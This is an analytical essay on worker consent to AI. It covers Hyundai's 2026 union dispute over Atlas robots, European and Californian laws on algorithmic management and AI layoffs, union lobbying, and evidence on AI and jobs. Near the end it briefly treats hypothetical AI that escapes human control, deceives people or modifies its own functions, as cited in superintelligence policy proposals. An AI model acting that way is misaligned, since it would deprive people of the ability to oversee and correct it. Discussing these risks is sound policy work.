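The union at Hyundai relied on its ability to stop production. In early January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented the production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot from its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a trade fair in Las Vegas. According to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), the group planned to mass-produce the robots in Georgia and use them alongside people in the same factory. Their first task, from 2028, would be to sort parts into the order workers need them. Chea (2026) reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Optimus joins Tesla's line, but Atlas can't even cross Hyundai's plant* that Hyundai's shares rose about 65 per cent within three weeks.

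On 22 January the union replied in a newsletter that not a single robot would enter the workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It warned of "employment shocks", according to ARY News' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026). Kim Ji-woong's *현대차 노조, 아틀라스 제동* (2026) reports that the union also compared the cost of workers and robots. It said that three workers who keep one post running round the clock cost 300 million won a year, whereas a robot costs only its upkeep after purchase.

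Other estimates suggest the union had a point. The Asia Business Daily (2026) prices an Atlas at about 200 million won, and The Korea Times (2026) puts its upkeep at up to 14 million won a year. A robot that could do all three jobs would pay for itself in under nine months. But nobody has shown that Atlas can do them, and Boston Dynamics does not expect to move it from sorting parts to assembling them until about 2030.

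The union also complained that Hyundai had moved production to its plant in Georgia, leaving two Korean factories short of work. Jang Jaehoon, the group's vice-chairman, had already told reporters in Las Vegas that robots would take on dangerous and repetitive tasks and create new kinds of work.

In annual wage talks that began on 6 May, the union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" and a bonus equal to 30 per cent of the previous year's net profit, according to Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. The union's focus had shifted since its January warning, which demanded agreement before any robot arrived. The AI demand in the wage talks was mainly about displacement, and Hyundai could have met it by promising jobs while keeping the decision about robots to itself.

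In June, Hyundai told the union that existing laws offered enough protection and that it was too early to predict how AI would affect employment, according to Herald Economy's *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. This sounds odd, since Hyundai was planning to use more than 25,000 robots, although it had not yet scheduled any for Korea.

A new law, the "Yellow Envelope Act", strengthened the union's position. Parliament passed it in August 2025, and it took effect in 2026. Korean unions could previously strike only over working conditions. The Act also lets them strike over business decisions that affect those conditions, according to Yoon & Yang's *National Assembly Passes "Yellow Envelope Act"* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. It also limits the damages that employers can claim from strikers. The Act made a strike over robots much safer for the union but did not give it a veto.

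Members voted to authorise a strike on 24 June. Lee reports that more than 86 per cent of about 40,000 members voted in favour, while Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*, gives 92 per cent. Both may be right if the lower figure is a share of all members and the higher one a share of those who voted, which would mean a turnout of about 94 per cent.

The stoppages began on 13 July, when workers on both shifts started leaving two hours early. The union wanted monthly salaries instead of hourly wages, so that members would not lose pay if robots cut their hours, and retirement at 65 instead of 60. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, points out that the union was not trying to ban robots, and likens its demands to negotiating a surrender before the battle has started.

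Hyundai denied that the strike was about robots. It said that the talks did not cover the possible use of robots in Korea and that the union's demands concerned pay, bonuses and retirement, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. This is hard to reconcile with the June session, where AI was a main item on the agenda. But Hyundai was probably right that money mattered more to the strikers, so the dispute is weaker evidence of anger about robots than many headlines suggested.

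On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years. By then each worker had been on strike for 60 hours, and the assembly lines had lost 120 hours over two shifts. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) cites industry estimates of about 55,200 lost vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in lost sales. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026) puts lost sales at more than 1 trillion won, or about $724 million. The higher figure is probably more accurate, since it implies a plausible price of roughly 42 million won per vehicle. Neither figure measures lost profit, because Hyundai did not pay for parts it never used and hoped to make up some of the output later in the year.

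### What the union won

Hyundai Motor and its union reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. Reuters saw the text of the agreement, and AsiaOne published the Reuters report as *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026).

| Subject | What the union sought | What Hyundai agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Robots in the plants | None without an agreement | Share information on new projects and respond jointly to changes in the industry |
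| Jobs | Guaranteed employment as AI arrives | Discuss employment when it rolls out new businesses, and hire 500 technical workers |
| Retirement | At 65 instead of 60 | At 65, if the law changes |
| Performance bonus | 30 per cent of net profit | 400 per cent of monthly base pay, plus 12.7 million won and 15 shares |

The union asked for a veto and got something between notice and consultation. Hyundai has to tell the union about its projects and discuss jobs, but the reported terms don't stop it from bringing in robots if the talks fail. A "joint response" could mean almost anything. The company also says the union agreed that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) are essential to Hyundai's survival, which will make it more awkward for the union to refuse them later.

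The promise of 500 new workers is more concrete, but it is small. Kwon and Hwang (2026) report in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* that Hyundai will hire 200 in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028, while more than 2,000 production workers reach retirement age every year. The hires would replace about one in eight of those who retire over two years. Kwon and Hwang see the deal as a trade in which the company got automation and the union got jobs. That view seems generous to Hyundai, which could shrink its workforce by some 3,500 in that time without dismissing anyone, although it rehires some retirees on temporary contracts.

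The strikes may not have improved the terms on AI. Hyundai's sister company Kia reached a tentative agreement on the same day, with a similar promise to respond jointly to industrial change and protect jobs, and was close to a sixth year without a strike, according to iNews24's *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의* (2026). Kia's union may have benefited from the pressure that Hyundai's union had applied. But Kia made its promise without a strike, so the promise cannot have been a large concession.

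Members ratified the Hyundai deal on 31 August, with 61.55 per cent voting in favour. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) reports 19,183 votes in favour and 11,914 against. About a fifth of the 39,638 members did not vote, so those in favour made up 48 per cent of the membership. The union valued the package at around 40 million won per member, and Hyundai also dropped ten legal claims for damages. Most of those who voted preferred this deal to more strikes, but the result is not evidence that they consented to robots, because the agreement contained no plan to introduce any.

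One of Korea's most powerful unions thus dropped its demand for a veto, at least for now. Members may have cared more about the bonus. They also had little reason to lose more wages over robots not yet scheduled for their plants, and they can strike again if Hyundai schedules them.

### Holdouts, relocation and outsiders

Hyundai's history gives some reason to doubt opponents' claim that unions would use a veto to block useful machines or extract as much money as they can. Woo and Kim report in *Survival Crisis Halts 'Solo Labor Row'* that in 2020 the same union consented to "One-Kit", a production method likely to need fewer workers. The union put reassignment and gradual staff reduction through retirement ahead of higher wages. A union that expects to deal with the same employer for decades has good reason not to ruin it. Still, the 2026 talks took 111 days without settling the question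 of robots. Supporters of a veto could agree to send a deadlock to arbitration after a deadline, but workers would then have codetermination rather than a veto.

Relocation is a more serious problem. On 22 September, three weeks after the deal, Hyundai announced the full opening of a centre in Georgia where it trains Atlas for factory work. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, reports that the group plans to expand the centre roughly tenfold and to use about 25,000 of the robots worldwide over the next few years. Hyundai had chosen Georgia before the union made its demand, and American tariffs give it another reason to build there, so the dispute did not drive the robots abroad. But a veto covering only Korean plants would not have stopped Hyundai from using them elsewhere.

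The insurer's figures show how much relocation can weaken a veto. Suppose the insurer could hand the claims work to a foreign contractor that uses the same system, at an extra cost of $3 million. It would then gain $9 million without paying the handlers, so it would offer them at most $3 million to allow the system in their own office. That is less than half of their $7.2 million loss, but they would be better off accepting it than losing their jobs to the contractor.

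A union can deal with this by also demanding a veto over relocation and outsourcing. Yoon & Yang expect that Korean unions may now be able to strike over relocation. But a union's veto does not bind rival companies. Chea reports that Tesla has no company-wide union and has already tested its own humanoid robot at its Texas factory. If robots cut costs a lot, Tesla could undercut a carmaker whose union kept them out.

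Chea suggests that strong European unions have not obstructed humanoid robots, citing trials at BMW and Mercedes-Benz. These trials are poor evidence about codetermination because BMW's took place in South Carolina and Mercedes's in Hungary, where German works councils have no authority.

A veto is easier to defend when the people who hold it bear most of the consequences. Monitoring software mainly affects the workers it monitors, so it seems reasonable to require their agreement, with an arbitrator to settle deadlocks. Replacing workers also affects customers, suppliers and job seekers, so the case for a veto is weaker there than the case for a right to bargain before the employer commits itself, along with compensation close to what workers lose.

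The people with a veto may also be better protected than others in the same workplace. In the June talks, the Hyundai union asked the company to discuss the rights of subcontractors' employees, who do some of the work in its plants. Hyundai refused, saying they were not a party to the talks, and a labour commission was still considering whether it counted as their employer. The union deserves some credit for raising the matter and for winning jobs for 500 people who could not vote on the deal. But a veto for its members alone would let them agree to robots that replaced the subcontractors' employees.

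## The view that the law should protect every worker, with or without a union

The subcontractors' employees at Hyundai's plants were not represented when the union negotiated over robots. About 130 million American workers have no union to negotiate over AI for them either, according to Axios. Some unions, legislators and labour lawyers conclude that the law should set basic rights over AI at work, as it sets the minimum wage, and that unions should bargain for anything better.

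Besides reaching more people, a law binds a unionised employer's non-union rivals in the same country, and it does not depend on workers' power to strike.

Ordinary employment and company law offers workers little help. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that replacing someone with an AI tool does not in itself make a dismissal unfair, provided the employer chooses fairly whom to make redundant. Directors must act in their company's best interests, which in some countries includes considering employees, but employees have almost no way to enforce this duty.

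Workers in the European Union start from a better position, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises rights to information, consultation, collective bargaining and fair working conditions. But as Marciniak (2026) explains in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, the Charter binds EU institutions, and governments when they apply EU law. It does not give workers a legal right to challenge every private business decision, so a claims handler who objects to her insurer's AI system needs a more specific law.

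### What the laws give workers

Most of the new laws regulate algorithmic management but leave employers free to give people's work to the software.

| What workers get | Where | Would it help a handler whose job the AI system takes over? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | EU AI Act, Spain's Riders Law, California's SB 951 | Only SB 951, which would tell her that AI was the reason for a mass layoff |
| Human review | EU Platform Work Directive, California's SB 947 | Only if software helped to choose her for dismissal |
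| Limits on monitoring | EU AI Act, Platform Work Directive, California's AB 1883 | No |
| Consultation about management software | Platform Work Directive | No |
| Consultation about job cuts | Older EU and British laws on redundancy | Yes, through her representatives |
| A ban on replacement by AI | California's SB 928 and AB 2148 | No, because they cover only state university teachers and public school staff |

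The laws that would give the handlers the most say over displacement do not mention AI. A 1998 EU directive requires employers planning large job cuts to consult workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals or soften their effects. Cutting 80 of 200 jobs would be well above the directive's threshold. Britain has a similar rule for 20 or more redundancies, and where there is no union, the employer must consult elected representatives instead. These duties begin when the employer is considering dismissals, which may be after it has bought the system.

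### European laws on algorithmic management

Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a *high-risk* AI system on them. High-risk systems include those that select job applicants, influence promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or evaluate workers' performance.

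The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that the EU's institutions agreed in 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027. The insurer would then have to tell its handlers about a tool that graded their phone calls, but probably not about a system that settled claims without them, which they might well care about more.

One of the Act's limits on monitoring has applied since February 2025. It bars employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably rule out a tool like the one Kaiser tested on its advice nurses.

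Spain acted earlier, with a Riders Law in 2021 that came out of talks between the government, unions and employers' federations. The law is best known for presuming that food delivery riders are employees. It also requires employers in every industry to tell workers' representatives about the rules and parameters of any algorithm that affects working conditions, hiring or continued employment. This requirement gives representatives no right to object, and it doesn't cover workplaces that have no representatives. The presumption about riders also proved hard to enforce. The delivery company Glovo kept using self-employed riders until it announced in December 2024 that it would hire them.

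The Platform Work Directive gives people who work through apps the widest set of rights. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers can ask for a review of important decisions. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, or use data to predict whether they will join a union. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing software that monitors workers or makes decisions about them, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to advise the representatives.

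Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. On that day, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the European Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", which suggests that some had not finished. Even if fully implemented, the Directive would not help a courier whose platform switched to delivery robots, because it regulates how software manages couriers, not whether a platform keeps using them.

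Most European workers do not work through platforms, and the rules that protect them have gaps. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, point out that software can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They report that 42 per cent of surveyed EU employers already use AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrust it for that purpose.

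The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act that includes a chapter on algorithmic management. At the end of November 2026, Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, which usually takes well over a year. Susanna Salovaara, who lobbies in Brussels for two Finnish union federations, fears that the political climate will weaken the rules, according to Demokraatti's *Pomoni on algoritmi* (2026).

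### California's No Robo Bosses law

California's legislature passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" and to a restriction on basing decisions about workers on customer ratings.

In 2026 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, introduced SB 947, which dropped both provisions. Under it, employers would not have to tell workers before using a system to make decisions about them. The veto thus removed the part of the bill that came closest to giving workers a say and left the parts that protect them once a system is running.

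Supporters had good examples of why people need that protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an official analysis of the bill, describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. Some drivers lost bonuses as a result. A person who watched the video could have corrected the error quickly.

The legislature weakened the bill further over the summer. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text, which differs from the June draft in several ways.

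| Subject | June 2026 draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human check on a dismissal based mainly on AI | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may rely on the same data that the AI used |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned only as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |
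| The worker's access to her data | A copy of the past 12 months' data | A description of the data |

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. From then on, if an AI score leads an insurer to dismiss a claims handler for working too slowly, a person must confirm the decision first, and the insurer must tell the handler in writing that it relied mainly on AI. But the reviewer may just reread the figures that produced the score, and could repeat the mistake if those figures count a difficult claim as an easy one.

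The civil penalty is $500 per violation, less than two days' pay for a handler earning $75,000 a year. Officials who take an employer to court can also seek punitive damages, so a large employer could owe more than the $500.

### Telling workers that AI took their jobs

Newsom also signed SB 951 that day, which deals with displacement itself. Californian workplaces with at least 75 employees already have to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within 30 days. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the employer must now say so in the notice, list the jobs and tasks affected, and name the type of system.

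The first version went much further. It required 90 days' notice of AI layoffs affecting as few as 25 workers, according to the law firm Ogletree. A summer draft gave displaced workers at larger employers the first chance to bid for other jobs there, and protected them from dismissal without good cause during the notice period. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026), the draft would also have required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI.

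The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), contains none of this. Instead, it requires state officials to report to the legislature on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028, and they may recommend a duty to disclose hiring stops. This was a significant loss, because the Danish evidence suggests that firms adjust to AI mainly by hiring less. An insurer that shrank its department from 200 handlers to 120 by not replacing people who left would not have to notify anyone under SB 951.

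The law also relies on employers to say honestly why they are cutting jobs. In March 2025 New York added a question about automation and AI to its layoff notices, and Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 employers had answered yes. AI may have caused few of those layoffs, but some companies seem to exaggerate its role to investors while leaving it off the state's form. In a survey of American hiring managers by Resume.org, which the California committee cites, 59 per cent said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders".

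Two other Californian laws do protect jobs. SB 928 prohibits the California State University from replacing its teaching staff with AI, and AB 2148 requires public school employees and contractors to be people, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Neither law gives teachers a say, so a teacher who would gladly accept an AI colleague in exchange for higher pay cannot do so.

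The state can also pay employers to keep people. A new tax credit gives local news outlets $20,000 a year for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each one after that. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) counts this as a law on AI and labour, because an outlet that replaces reporters with software loses the credits for them. A newsroom with eight reporters would lose $45,000 a year by replacing three. That might change a close decision, but it is much less than the three reporters' salaries.

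Newsom vetoed AB 2656, which would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before developing, buying or requiring generative AI to do their members' work. The bill had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 2 (GovBuddy, *AB 2656*, 2026).

The veto is hard to reconcile with a law that Newsom signed a year earlier. The California Legislature's *AB-339 Local public employee organizations* requires local agencies to give unions 45 days' notice before seeking a contractor to do work that falls within union members' jobs. A city must therefore notify a clerk's union before seeking an outside firm to do her work, but the state has no equivalent rule for a chatbot that the city runs itself.

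### Bills in Congress

The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backs four federal bills, according to Axios. The No Robot Bosses Act would stop employers from relying only on software for decisions such as hiring and dismissal. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would make employers disclose how they monitor workers, and would ban some kinds of monitoring. The AI Civil Rights Act would require independent tests for discrimination in systems that make important decisions about people. The No Fakes Act, the only one of the four based on individual consent, would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness.

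A separate bill by Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would make large companies report layoffs and unfilled jobs caused by AI to the Labor Department. These reports would include the hiring information that California dropped.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass will lapse when its term ends in January. None of them would give workers a right to negotiate over whether their employer adopts AI. The PRO Act would make it easier to form a union, which could try to negotiate over that decision.

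### How unions took the issue into politics

A union that cannot get AI terms from an employer can ask a legislature for them and offer votes, money and campaign volunteers in return. Early in 2026, union leaders told Newsom, who may run for president in 2028, that their support would depend on a package of nine AI bills. He signed seven, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

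It is hard to know how much the threat mattered. Newsom had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, but the 2026 versions of some were weaker, and the public had become more worried about AI. He was also due to leave office in January 2027, so support for a presidential campaign was the main thing unions could still offer or withhold. The AFL-CIO said it was too early to discuss an endorsement.

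Unions asked for a say in how employers use AI, but they mostly got legal protections for workers. None of the new Californian laws described here lets workers influence an employer's decision to adopt AI. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, praised the laws but said working people were still a long way from having a say in how AI is developed and used at work. Legislators may find protections easier to grant because a ban on cameras in toilets costs employers little, whereas a right to negotiate could affect every purchase.

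The AFL-CIO made giving workers a say central to its Workers First Initiative on AI, launched in October 2025. The programme calls for stronger bargaining rights, training, limits on surveillance, and a role for workers in AI research. It is fairly optimistic in tone, and Mills Rodrigo (2025) reports in *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* that the federation sees a path to better and safer work if employers follow fair rules. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley found that American unions largely agree that workers should be involved in how AI is designed and used.

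Unions agree less on AI itself. The electrical workers' union expects to grow by building data centres and power plants. The American Federation of Teachers has accepted a share of $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. The Teamsters, who represent lorry drivers, want a human aboard every self-driving lorry. Newsom has twice vetoed bills to require this, and Colorado's governor vetoed a similar one in 2025. Those bills would have blocked large savings for private companies, while the bans on replacing workers that Newsom did sign cover only public education.

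Unions have also had to defend the states' right to pass such laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Teamsters called the plan a "power grab by Big Tech", and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could still override California's No Robo Bosses law before it takes effect.

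Supporters of a national standard reasonably object to fifty sets of rules, but a federal law would resolve that objection only if it gave workers some protection. The day before Newsom signed the Californian bills, Trump announced a voluntary accord under which technology leaders would "self-police" AI development, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, an insurance clerk would have no way to enforce it.

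The unions can use California as a model for what to ask of other candidates in the 2028 elections. The AFL-CIO has an AI task force for its state federations, led by the heads of the California and Massachusetts federations. Massachusetts unions already want similar laws.

In 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main British union federation, published a model bill that would oblige employers to consult unions before using high-risk AI on workers. Before that year's election, the Labour Party promised to make employers consult and negotiate before introducing surveillance technology, but its main labour law, the Employment Rights Act 2025, does not include this duty. The TUC's Welsh branch renewed the demand for consultation in November 2026 after a workshop with 20 union representatives, saying that employers often exclude workers from discussions about AI (Shipton, 2026, *Employees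 must have a say before AI is introduced to workplaces*).

### Cost, speed and competition

Employers object first to the cost. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 947 would regulate even low-risk software, expose small firms to lawsuits over minor mistakes, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Two insurance industry associations also opposed it. The final text addresses some of these objections, since an employer that uses AI only to plan shifts does not have to give notice. The point about bias is fair, because human managers discriminate too, but the law allows AI-based dismissals that a person has checked.

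The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, made a better argument against the summer draft of SB 951. It questioned why someone who loses her job to software should have more rights than a colleague who loses hers in a recession, when both have the same rent to pay. This is a good reason to give rights such as a first bid on other jobs to workers in all large layoffs, as Europe does with consultation. It is a weaker objection to the final law, which gives displaced workers only extra information.

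Public employers worry more about delay. Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* (2026) describes an AI system that spots wildfires before anyone calls for help, and another that halves the time Los Angeles County takes to process building permits. Wildfire detection shouldn't be delayed for union talks, but AB 2656 required only notice, not agreement. Public agencies often take months to buy software, so the 45-day notice period could usually run during the purchase. An exception for emergencies would have dealt with most of the remaining delays.

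Governments also fear losing business to places with fewer rules. A Californian insurer could move its claims department to Nevada. A law that adds one page to a layoff notice seems unlikely to make it do so, but a law that blocked automation would give it a much stronger reason. This may help explain why governments have been more willing to ban the replacement of workers in schools, which cannot move, than in industries that can.

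### Rights that workers do not use

Some pro-labour critics doubt that individual rights do much for workers without an organisation to back them. To use such a right, a worker has to know she has it, suspect that software affected her, and risk annoying an employer she depends on. Aloisi and De Stefano add that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system shortly before it is installed. They want the law to guarantee collective bargaining over how systems are designed and introduced.

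There is decent evidence for this doubt. In *The Effect of Unions on the Receipt of Unemployment Insurance Benefits* (1997), John Budd and Brian McCall found that American blue-collar workers with a union were about 23 per cent more likely to receive unemployment benefit than similar workers without one. Both groups have a legal right to the benefit, but unions can tell their members about it and help them claim.

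Employers may also ignore a law if nobody checks whether they comply. New York City requires firms that use automated hiring tools to publish an audit for bias. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) examined 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have used such tools, or may have decided that the law did not apply to them, but applicants had no way to tell why an audit was missing.

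Workers have had more success when an organisation took up their case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to drivers whose accounts it had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that the human role was little more than symbolic. The drivers relied on individual rights under EU data protection law, but they had the support of a drivers' union, and few drivers could have pursued a case lasting almost three years alone.

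Defenders can reply that a right may protect people who never use it. An insurer that knows a dismissed handler could ask about her data may check its software more carefully, and a public official can enforce the law without waiting for a complaint. A statute can also encourage bargaining, because a union contract may waive SB 947 if the waiver is clear and the contract provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A unionised employer that finds the statutory procedure awkward has a reason to negotiate a different one, while a non-union employer has to follow the law.

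## The view that developing AI needs public consent, not only its use at work

California's new laws protect people who already have an employer, and mostly apply once that employer has an AI system to use. Some campaigners, politicians and unions think the decision that matters comes earlier, when a company develops the system. They want the public to agree before anyone builds the most powerful kinds of AI.

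Supporters of this view argue partly that consent at work can come too late. Once an AI claims system is on sale, an insurer's 200 claims handlers can refuse it and still lose their jobs because rival insurers buy it.

Seeking consent only at work also leaves some people out. Even a strong handlers' union does not represent people the insurer never hires, its suppliers' workers abroad, or freelancers.

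### People whom no employer has to ask

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) takes this estimate from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers say employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off. If that is right, a duty to consult existing staff could not have helped them.

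The estimate cannot show how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The gap also depends heavily on the trend they chose, since growth two-thirds of a percentage point a year slower since 2019 would account for all of it. Their evidence on job advertisements is somewhat better. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

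RAISE US has reasons both to understate AI's effects and to overstate them. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) reports that its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and that it started with more than $500 million to spend on education and training.

Payroll records are stronger evidence that AI is responsible. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen 16 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones, while experienced workers' employment held steady. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a firm that cut hiring in every occupation because of interest rates would not produce this relative decline.

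But Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment. They looked at whole occupations, so the averages could mask losses among beginners. The two studies' findings on pay also differ. Edlich and Slok found slower wage growth where people use AI most, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms mainly adjusted how many people they employed.

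Workers abroad have even less say in the talks. Suppose the insurer pays a contractor in Manila to answer policyholders' calls, then switches to a chatbot. The call agents never worked for the insurer, and the insurer's union has no authority to bargain for them. They could negotiate with the contractor, but the insurer made the decision to switch.

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in 70 quarterly readings since 2009. Among workers in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8 per cent reach the better-paid technical and customer-success roles. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less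 money.

Revelio notes only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots. In its data, call centres in middle-income countries grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be something specific to call centres, such as customers doing more for themselves on websites.

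The Philippines seems to be a counterexample. Its call-centre workforce nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to a Fortune story summarised in Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. Much of that growth may have come before the global peak. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that when language becomes easier to trade across borders, so does labour, so AI may bring work to Manila before it takes any away.

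Freelancers have a different problem because there may be no decision for them to contest. When a magazine editor tries an image generator instead of hiring an illustrator, nobody is dismissed, but the illustrator is offered less work. Illustrators could try to organise, but American competition law can treat self-employed people who agree on their rates as a price-fixing cartel.

### Who counts as affected

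Supporters of public consent often appeal to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Medieval rulers summoning parliaments quoted the Roman law maxim that what touches all should be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle a modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970).

Taken literally, the principle gives people a say in decisions that others should be free to make alone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. Defenders of AI companies can similarly argue that a firm doesn't need a competitor's consent to build a better product, even if the product ruins that competitor.

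It is also hard to say whom a decision will affect before it is made. If developers sell a claims system only in Canada, it affects Canadian claims handlers, but if they abandon it, that decision affects the policyholders who would have paid less. Robert Goodin argued in a 2007 article that consistently giving affected people a say means including everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which for most large decisions is nearly everyone in the world.

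A narrower principle would give a say only to people who are subject to someone's power. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, apply this principle to governments that use algorithms to allocate welfare or decide immigration claims. They argue that such systems need authorisation from representative bodies entitled to refuse them. The principle fits a welfare office, which can cut off someone's income, better than it fits a company training a model, because training a model doesn't involve giving anyone orders.

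This view seems most workable when it gives the public a say only over effects that are severe, hard to avoid and hard to reverse. An AI system that escaped human control would have such effects on everybody. A system that settles insurance claims would have them on a small group at most, and a national vote seems a poor way to protect 80 people. The case for public consent is therefore stronger on grounds of safety than on grounds of work. That would change if AI could do most paid jobs, since nearly every household that lives on wages would then be affected, but employment figures so far show nothing close to that.

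### Superintelligence and "public buy-in"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The signatories ask governments to prohibit *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in".

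The second condition makes this the clearest demand for public consent so far, but the signatories did not say whose support would count or how to measure it. The institute also published a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Because the question was about safety, the answers give little idea of what people would think of a safe system that took their jobs.

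The statement's preamble lists "human economic obsolescence" among the dangers, alongside loss of freedom and extinction, but neither condition mentions work. A safe and popular superintelligence could therefore meet both conditions and still put every claims handler out of work.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

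The bill would also ban systems with warning signs such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

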